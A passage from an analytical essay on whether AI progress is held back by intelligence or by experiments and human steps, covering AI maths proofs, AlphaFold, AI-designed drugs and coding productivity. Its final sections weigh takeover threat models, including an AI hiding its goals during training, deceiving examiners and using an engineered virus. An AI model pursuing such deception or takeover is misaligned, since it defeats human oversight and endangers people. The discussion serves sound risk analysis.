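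About 10,000 agents, each running an unreleased OpenAI model, worked together for 88 hours to find this solution. They produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. If all of them worked the whole time, a single agent would have needed about a century. An OpenAI researcher put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Four days is very fast for a problem this old, but the amount of work involved shows that the solution was not obvious to the system that found it.

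People also guided the search. OpenAI's researchers started it after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They assigned different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to the problem. They also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the other groups.

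The agents also had earlier human work to build on. According to Quanta Magazine, the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method of combining infinitely many layers of smooth flow into one flow that breaks down. The prize problem requires the force driving the flow to be smooth, and theirs was not. OpenAI's agents overcame this last obstacle. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. The problem was therefore closer to a solution when the agents began than its age suggests.

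GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours. The Lean check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, though people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution when International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* appeared in September.

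Credit is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on closely related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said anonymized data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out.

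OpenAI initially set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, but it has not published a solution to any of the five besides Navier–Stokes. Those five received less effort because OpenAI moved agents from them to Navier–Stokes. Still, their solutions were evidently not obvious to a system that could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### The 722 manuscripts

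On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The unreleased model that wrote them had been given about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain problems, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

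OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. That is far less than the Navier–Stokes effort, and it suggests that many open problems do not need a huge search. But this average leaves out the failures. If each family answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them. If the failures took as long as the successes, including them would bring the total to about 32 hours per family.

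About 42 percent of the main results in this work had a computer-checked Lean proof, according to Infobae's late-November article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credited outside experts. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the total, but one day was far too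 short to check the rest, so the true share with errors is probably higher.

Mathematicians have reached different verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era for mathematics. In an account published by Information Age, a mathematician said a colleague had tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

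These reactions point to a gap in the definition of an easy problem. D(m, p) measures how long a mind takes to solve a problem, but not how long other minds take to understand the solution. An AI can solve a problem quickly and leave people with the new problem of finding out whether the answer is right and why.

### Failed attempts and borrowed ideas

Most of the impressive results come from AI companies, which choose what to announce. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that Astra had produced. The computation cost only about $2,000, according to the newsletter Generative AI. But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many. Without that number, readers can't judge how reliably Astra solves such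 problems, because the ten successes could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000.

A better comparison, from the same newsletter, involves a problem that Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, half solved in 2016. GPT-5.5 made no progress on the other half, but Astra solved it about three weeks later. This is a single case, and Yuen may not have given GPT-5.5 as much computation as OpenAI gave Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, relayed reports that two older models could also prove one of the ten results once someone asked them to. That result may have gone unproved because nobody had asked an existing model to prove it, rather than because it required a more intelligent one.

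It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom did not know about. The ten results of August 2026 were more substantial, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

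The Erdős test avoids most of these problems. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance, reported every failure and published the cost. No model could have memorized a solution because none existed, though Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledged that a solution to an open problem may still combine known ideas, as human solutions often do. The test's success rate of 3 percent within the budget is therefore a better guide to what Astra could do with an important open problem than any company's list of successes.

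### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have sometimes underestimated this progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked specialists and experienced forecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The median answer was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among forecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

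More recent expectations have gone out of date even faster. In early 2026, the First Proof project tested AI on research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Scientific American reported that the results were lukewarm, as some mathematicians had expected. In the second round, Adamczewski and Bloom report, AI systems produced at least one passing solution for seven of the ten problems.

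These failures are a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI won't be able to do in mathematics within a few years. They are weaker evidence that every problem will become easy, because a forecaster who is wrong about when something will be achieved can still be right that limits exist. Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years.

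## AI systems on problems that need experiments and other people

Biologists, unlike mathematicians, have to test their ideas on molecules, cells or patients. New software needs people to review, release and use it. AI has made some steps in both fields much faster, so we can see how much the remaining steps slow the whole process.

### AlphaFold and the data behind it

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape may take months or years. They often have to grow a crystal of the protein and infer the positions of its atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. The prediction problem is to work out the shape from the sequence alone.

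Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested methods for predicting protein shapes against shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. For the hardest proteins, the best entries scored around 40 for about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all proteins was 92, and its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

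AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven. The archive's managers estimate that determining one structure costs about $100,000 on average, so the training data cost roughly $17 billion to produce. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close in the folded protein.

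People who think data is the bottleneck point out that AlphaFold needed data from half a century of experiments. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* likewise attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialized data that scientists collected over decades. People who think intelligence is the bottleneck reply that everyone had access to the same data archive, which grew by less than half between 2016 and 2020 while scores on hard proteins doubled. AlphaFold needed both the data and a better method, so its success is about equally likely on either view and doesn't show which is right.

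Varying the amount of data is a better test. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, and trained it on random samples of the archive. When trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the data, OpenFold was at first almost as accurate as when trained on the full set. With 1,000 chains, it did about as well as the 2018 AlphaFold. The archive had 10,000 structures by about 1999, which suggests that a better method could have replaced many later experiments. But OpenFold also used millions of related sequences that biologists did not have in 1999, and DeepMind's engineers had developed the method with the full archive available for training and testing.

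AlphaFold cannot predict everything a biologist wants to know about a protein. It does not reproduce the path by which a chain folds, and it often misses the effect of a single mutation. Many proteins also change shape as they work. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two different folds. Even with hundreds of thousands of predictions, it captured the switch for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data, compared with 35 percent of those that were probably in it. AlphaFold therefore seems to have relied partly on memorized structures when predicting these proteins.

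AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how a protein binds to DNA or to a drug molecule. But a doctor who knows that a drug will bind to a protein still does not know whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

### An AI-designed drug in clinical trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months, and the company settled on the molecule in early 2021. Steven Paul and colleagues estimated in 2010 that these stages usually take about four and a half years.

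Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the first results on whether rentosertib works in June 2025, more than four years after Insilico chose the molecule. They gave 71 patients in China the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose, the amount of air they could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

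This is encouraging, but the trial was small and designed mainly to test safety. Based on the published margins of error, the difference of about 119 millilitres is uncertain by roughly 125 in either direction, so chance could still explain it. A larger trial is needed to settle the question, and such trials usually follow patients for a year because the disease progresses slowly.

The table compares AI-discovered drugs with the industry's record. The average times and past success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, which studied trials between 2011 and 2020. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the AI-discovered drugs that had completed each phase by the end of 2023.

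| Stage | Main question | Average time | Past success rate | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 58% | no data |
| Approval | Do regulators accept the evidence? | 1.3 years | 91% | no data |

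The advantage in phase 1 is probably real and suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, though companies may have chosen easier projects for their first AI drugs. In phase 2, where most drugs fail because they do not help patients enough, ten drugs are too few to show a difference. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. If AI improved only phase 1, a drug's overall chance of approval would rise from about 8 to 13 percent.

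Later results are mixed. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. An approved drug already targeted the same protein, so zasocitinib's designers knew the approach could work. In May 2025 Recursion stopped developing REC-994, a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. The company had found the drug by using AI to analyse images of cells.

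Cutting design time to 18 months shortens the whole process by a smaller proportion, because the later stages still take years. Paul and colleagues allowed another year for laboratory and animal tests, and clinical trials and approval take 10.5 years on average. The whole process therefore takes about 16 years with conventional design, 13 at Insilico's speed and 11.5 if design takes no time. Slow tasks limit overall progress in the same way in Jones's model.

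A more intelligent designer could also shorten the trials by inventing better drugs. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is proportional to

1 / (size of the benefit)²,

so a drug that helps twice as much needs only a quarter as many patients. Amodei's example was the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna and its partners designed theirs in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it 11 months later, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers.

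That was far faster than usual because the vaccine worked very well, governments paid for factories in advance, and the virus was spreading so quickly that enough volunteers soon caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. Testing still took over 150 times as long as design. In a trial of a drug for a slow disease, results take longer to appear. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients, however well the drug works. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

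A low success rate matters much less when tests are quick and harmless. Researchers have used AI to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that only about 5 percent of the designs worked and that half of those had acquired mutations. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 59 designs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. Researchers could not test 59 poorly understood drugs on patients to find one that helps.

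### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A dispute in September 2026 also concerned phages. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

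The researchers asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of these enzymes. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, they identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, examined about 3,500 more closely and selected the 20 most compelling. One copy noticed the repeats beside an unusual enzyme, measured their spacing and searched the scientific literature before reporting them. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this kind of analysis.

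In Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues make a version of the bottleneck claim. They argue that such discoveries are limited by people's ability to examine the DNA sequences biologists have already collected. Standard software searches only for features someone has specified in advance, and experts cannot read billions of sequences to look for surprises.

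The history of this example partly supports them. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that one phage genome containing the system had been public since 2021. The scientists who published it had described the enzyme but not the repeats or the partner gene. Anthropic also gave the DNA to seven of its models. When the researchers pasted the sequence into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts. When they supplied it as files along with analysis tools, one model's rate dropped to 32 percent, and in many attempts it never read enough of the sequence at once to see more than one repeat.

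Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022 and studied them with colleagues for four years. The group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Claude later used. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

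Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had. He said that either information about his research might have reached the model through its training, or the search might have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggested. He considered the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations.

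Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that reply. If Mestre's drafts influenced the model, the result is little evidence of Claude's ability to make discoveries. If they did not, two groups found the same system independently, as has often happened in science. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside another family of enzymes, which they had found with an AI model trained only on DNA.

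Claude's 21-hour search covered only the first step of the work, while Mestre's group studied the enzymes and their RNA over four years, so the two times are not directly comparable. Both also needed the 2022 experiment, which someone had to carry out. Still, if Claude found the system without help from Mestre's drafts, it saved a great deal of time on the first step.

Nobody yet knows what ART does. Scientists at Anthropic did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments showed that the repeats produce several short RNAs. They have not shown that the system can edit genes. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, they still have to establish whether the enzyme is active and whether it uses those RNAs. Getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge took 25 years with CRISPR, and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London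 told CNN that this stage is most of the work.

### Can AI teach people laboratory skills?

AI also depends on people or robots to carry out its experiments. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. AI could instead tell an inexperienced person what to do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions without human guidance. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

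Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but chance could explain that difference too. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

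That range includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core sequence, but so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36 percent of the time.

The results are still evidence that access to a model with a lot of biological knowledge doesn't necessarily make a beginner good at experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. But some of the difficulty was intellectual. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always recognize the mistakes. Better models might make fewer such errors, so the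 trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. It also doesn't measure what an expert could do with AI.

### Writing software and releasing it

Software development doesn't require laboratory work, so it is a good place to look for delays caused by other people. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The researchers compared developers, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar developers one year earlier.

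AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code with the programmer, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for other programmers to review changes and add them to the main version, and a release is a numbered version for people to use.

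| Measure | Increase with autocomplete alone | Increase with all three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

The gains shrink at almost every step from writing code to releasing a product. Lines of code exaggerate the benefit because AI tends to write longer programs than necessary, but that does not explain the gap between commits and releases. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even larger gap between use and output with earlier tools. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

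Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing new versions. If AI doubles the number of proposed changes but reviewers work at the same speed, the extra changes have to wait. They fitted a model to the autocomplete results to measure how well more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Its elasticity of substitution was 0.25, which means AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. In Jones's formula, this would correspond to θ = −3, a much stronger bottleneck than the −1 he usually assumed.

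This explanation is plausible, but Demirer and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of results and did not measure how long changes waited for review. They described their model as highly stylized and did not claim that it identifies how software production works. Other possible reasons for the gap are that the autonomous agents in the study could not publish releases themselves, and that some companies may release new versions on a fixed schedule, however much code their programmers write.

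The bottleneck also seems to be moving. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while newer agents can create pull requests on their own. The increase in commits among early adopters of Claude Code, an interactive agent, grew sharply after Anthropic released a more capable model in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between writing and releasing software to narrow if AI takes over more of the later steps or learns to produce code that needs less review.

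Users can be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and it isn't clear from the data which explanation is right. People also want only a limited number of apps, and better programming would not change that.

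### Temporary delays and lasting limits

None of the AI systems in these studies was a superintelligence. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the GitHub data on agents end in December 2025. A much more capable system might review its own code reliably, explain laboratory techniques clearly or choose drugs that rarely fail. The steps that held people back when they used these systems may not be the ones that would hold back a far more capable one.

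Adoption also takes time, and a slow start can look like a permanent limit. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 that owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The benefits came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

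Software companies may be at a similar stage, with AI writing the code while people review it much as they did before. If the gap between commits and releases comes from old habits, it should shrink as companies reorganize, even if the models stay the same. If people don't trust AI's code, the gap should shrink once the code proves reliable. Lung fibrosis would still progress at the same rate, so researchers who need to know how patients are doing after a year would have to wait a year unless they found an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

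## What the claim contributes to arguments about catastrophic risk

A year-long clinical trial would slow even a superintelligence trying to cure a disease. Such limits may matter less in a conflict with people, because the superintelligence would only have to do better than they do.

### The danger argument in premises

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The publisher's description, on the website of the bookseller Schweitzer Online, gives the argument in two steps. Sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and they would then win a contest that "wouldn't even be close". A fuller version, with the universal claim as its fourth premise, is:

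1. Someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. Its makers cannot reliably control which goals it develops, and it develops goals that conflict with human survival.
3. It pursues those goals whenever it expects to succeed.
4. Every problem is obvious to it, including how to overcome human resistance.
5. Nothing else stops it, such as a lack of equipment or a warning that lets people shut it down in time.

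If all five premises are true, everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares need only a weaker form of premise 4. They argue that a superintelligence would find technologies and strategies that people cannot foresee, which could be true even if many problems remained hard for it.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is (making an AI pursue what its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The claim about intelligence mainly concerns the second question. It gives little support to premise 2, because a mind that found everything obvious would understand what its makers wanted but might not care.

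### Weaker versions of the fourth premise

Turing's proof rules out a computing mind that finds every problem obvious, so premise 4 is false as it stands. Even if it were true, it would not guarantee victory. In chess, a player with only a king loses within ten moves to an opponent who has a king and a queen and plays correctly. A mind that found chess obvious would foresee this defeat but could not prevent it. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes the same point about strategy in general, that some positions cannot be won however smart the player is.

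Under the restricted claim, premise 4 would read, "Most of the solvable problems people care about are easy for it." The easy problems would presumably include many in weapons design and computer security, but they might not include overcoming all human resistance, especially for a system that started with few resources.

The weakest useful version is that the system out-thinks its opponents in whatever decides the conflict. The book's website defends something close to this. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough. Speed could be one of them. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed 1,000 operations in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think

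1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times as fast as a person. This is an estimate of what hardware permits, and it does not show that anyone knows how to build such a mind.

The table shows what follows from each version, assuming that the system exists and is hostile, or in the last row helpful.

| Conclusion | Universal claim | Restricted claim | Out-thinks its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
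| It would win from any starting position | no | no | no |
| It would find a way around every safeguard that has a weakness | yes | most of them | not necessarily |
| It would use strategies that people had not foreseen | yes | very likely | likely |
| It would have the advantage in a conflict on equal terms | yes | yes | yes |
| It could find cures for most curable diseases, given time for experiments | yes | probably | not necessarily |

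If the argument uses only the weakest version of the claim, people may still be unable to foresee how they would lose, but the argument no longer establishes that they would certainly lose. Whether they would lose then depends on premise 5 and on how strong the AI is when the conflict begins.

The last row shows how the fear differs from the hope. An AI could defeat an opponent by being better than them, but it could be better than every doctor and still fail to cure a disease. Most of the limits in biology and physics therefore count more heavily against the hope than against the fear.

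One important exception is that an AI could not survive human extinction just by being smarter than its opponents. It would have to run the power stations and chip factories that people now run. That might take years of building and testing, which would give people time to notice. But people might build the robots and automated factories it would need themselves, for ordinary commercial reasons.

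### When a shared limit protects the weaker side

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that the laws of nature that constrain us would also constrain a superintelligence. But sharing those limits would not make us its equals. In June 1944, for example, neither the Allies nor the Germans could forecast the weather more than a few days ahead. Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel for 6 June. German forecasters, who had far fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue, and Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday. The Allies' slightly better forecast helped them achieve surprise, although it came from better data at least as much as from better thinking.

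A shared limit protects the weaker side if that side is already close to it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, a child can learn to force a draw, even against a superintelligence. In chess, the limit is too far above human play to protect people. In pinball, chaos limits everyone's planning, but a better player can still react faster. Critics of the danger argument therefore have to show that people, with their tools, are near the limit in the activities that would decide a conflict.

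A limit can also favour people if it makes something scarce that they already control. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that numbers, positions and resources matter more as strategy games become more complex, and that in the computer game StarCraft a minor change to the starting position could make it impossible for a superintelligence to win. A model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives an idea of how much numbers can matter. In a battle where everyone can fire at everyone, a side's strength is proportional to

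(effectiveness of each unit) × (number of units)².

A force with 1 percent of its opponent's numbers would need units 10,000 times as effective just to be equal.

But an intelligent system would have good reason to avoid such a battle. It could hide until it had more resources, turn people against one another, or choose a weapon that humans' greater numbers would not protect them from. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, an AI called Sable works in secret and eventually uses an engineered virus. Control of factories and armies would help people only if they recognised the conflict before they had lost it.

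### Long-term planning in a chaotic world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman challenged even the weakest version of the premise in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, but they distinguished short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their merits, from long-term ones. An engineer can test a bridge design before it is built, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. People could therefore use AI for short-term work and set the strategy themselves. The contest would then be between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by short-term AI, and the AI with long-term goals would dominate only if superior long-term planning were itself a large advantage.

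Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would bring a large advantage in long-term planning. They argued that in a chaotic world, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb and an elaborate plan with many branches loses most of its value. They supported this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If processing information well were the key to leadership, they would have expected leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

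They also expected long-term planning to be hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only after 50 correct steps and has a 10 percent chance of reaching a dead end at each one. Only about 0.5 percent of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰) would earn a reward to learn from. Nobody can return a company or a country to an earlier state and try again, as a chess program can with a position.

AI Impacts gave another explanation for the Swedish scores. If leaders also need charisma, and few people are exceptional in both intelligence and charisma, companies will often choose charisma over extra intelligence. An AI might not face the same trade-off. AI Impacts concluded that Barak and Edelman had given reasons to expect a smaller advantage, but had not shown that it would be close to zero.

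How much a small advantage matters depends on the conflict. If one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each independent contest, it has an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 contests and a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. This is a reasonable picture of competition between companies, where the loser of one contract can bid for the next. But if a secret plot has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and any failure exposes it, the plot has only a 35 percent chance of succeeding.

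The defenders also have to succeed repeatedly. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan that people cannot match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. If people had a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row.

Another reply to the argument from chaos is that if chaos made long-term plans useless, people could not have built railways and space stations. A critic could answer that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, so a better mind would find few more. That is very hard to show, because ordinary science still finds new ones and nobody expects it to stop. People can also control some chaotic systems instead of predicting them, for example by using rapid vibration to hold a double pendulum upright. These points are a good answer to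 the claim that chaos makes a dangerous superintelligence impossible, but they do not establish how many useful patterns remain.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* thought the essay neglected other routes to losing control, such as deception. An AI in training that had a long-term goal would have a reason to perform well on every short-term task, because good performance would keep the training from changing that goal. People could then choose it as their short-term assistant without knowing about the goal.

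### Intelligence and power

Other critics argue that intelligence matters less than power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines power as the ability to change one's environment. Like Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute modern people's power to better knowledge and tools rather than better brains. They consider AI another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people.

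Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. A more capable AI first gains power, and then acts against people's interests. Many people who fear superintelligence expect the first step to be unavoidable, so they try to prevent the second by aligning the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus the main defences on preventing the first. Organizations can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and shut it down automatically if it crosses a set limit. They can also try it on minor tasks first. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would withdraw it long before letting it run a factory.

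This is a strong answer to the idea that intelligence automatically brings power, but it is weaker against an AI that deliberately passes the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can look for it by examining a system's internals and using other AI. No one yet knows whether those methods will work on a system much smarter than its examiners. The essay also excludes military AI, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to give AI power before testing it thoroughly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology's gradual spread does not show that it resembles earlier technologies.

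The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the Spanish conquistadors as an example, and they provide some evidence for both sides of the argument. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. As the website notes, the Spaniards and Aztecs had much the same brains. The Spaniards had steel and horses, smallpox killed many of their opponents, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside them. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards from the capital with heavy losses in 1520, the Spaniards recovered among those allies. A small group can evidently defeat a much larger society by exploiting its divisions, but the conquest does not show how much greater intelligence could contribute to that kind of success.

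### Are people near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

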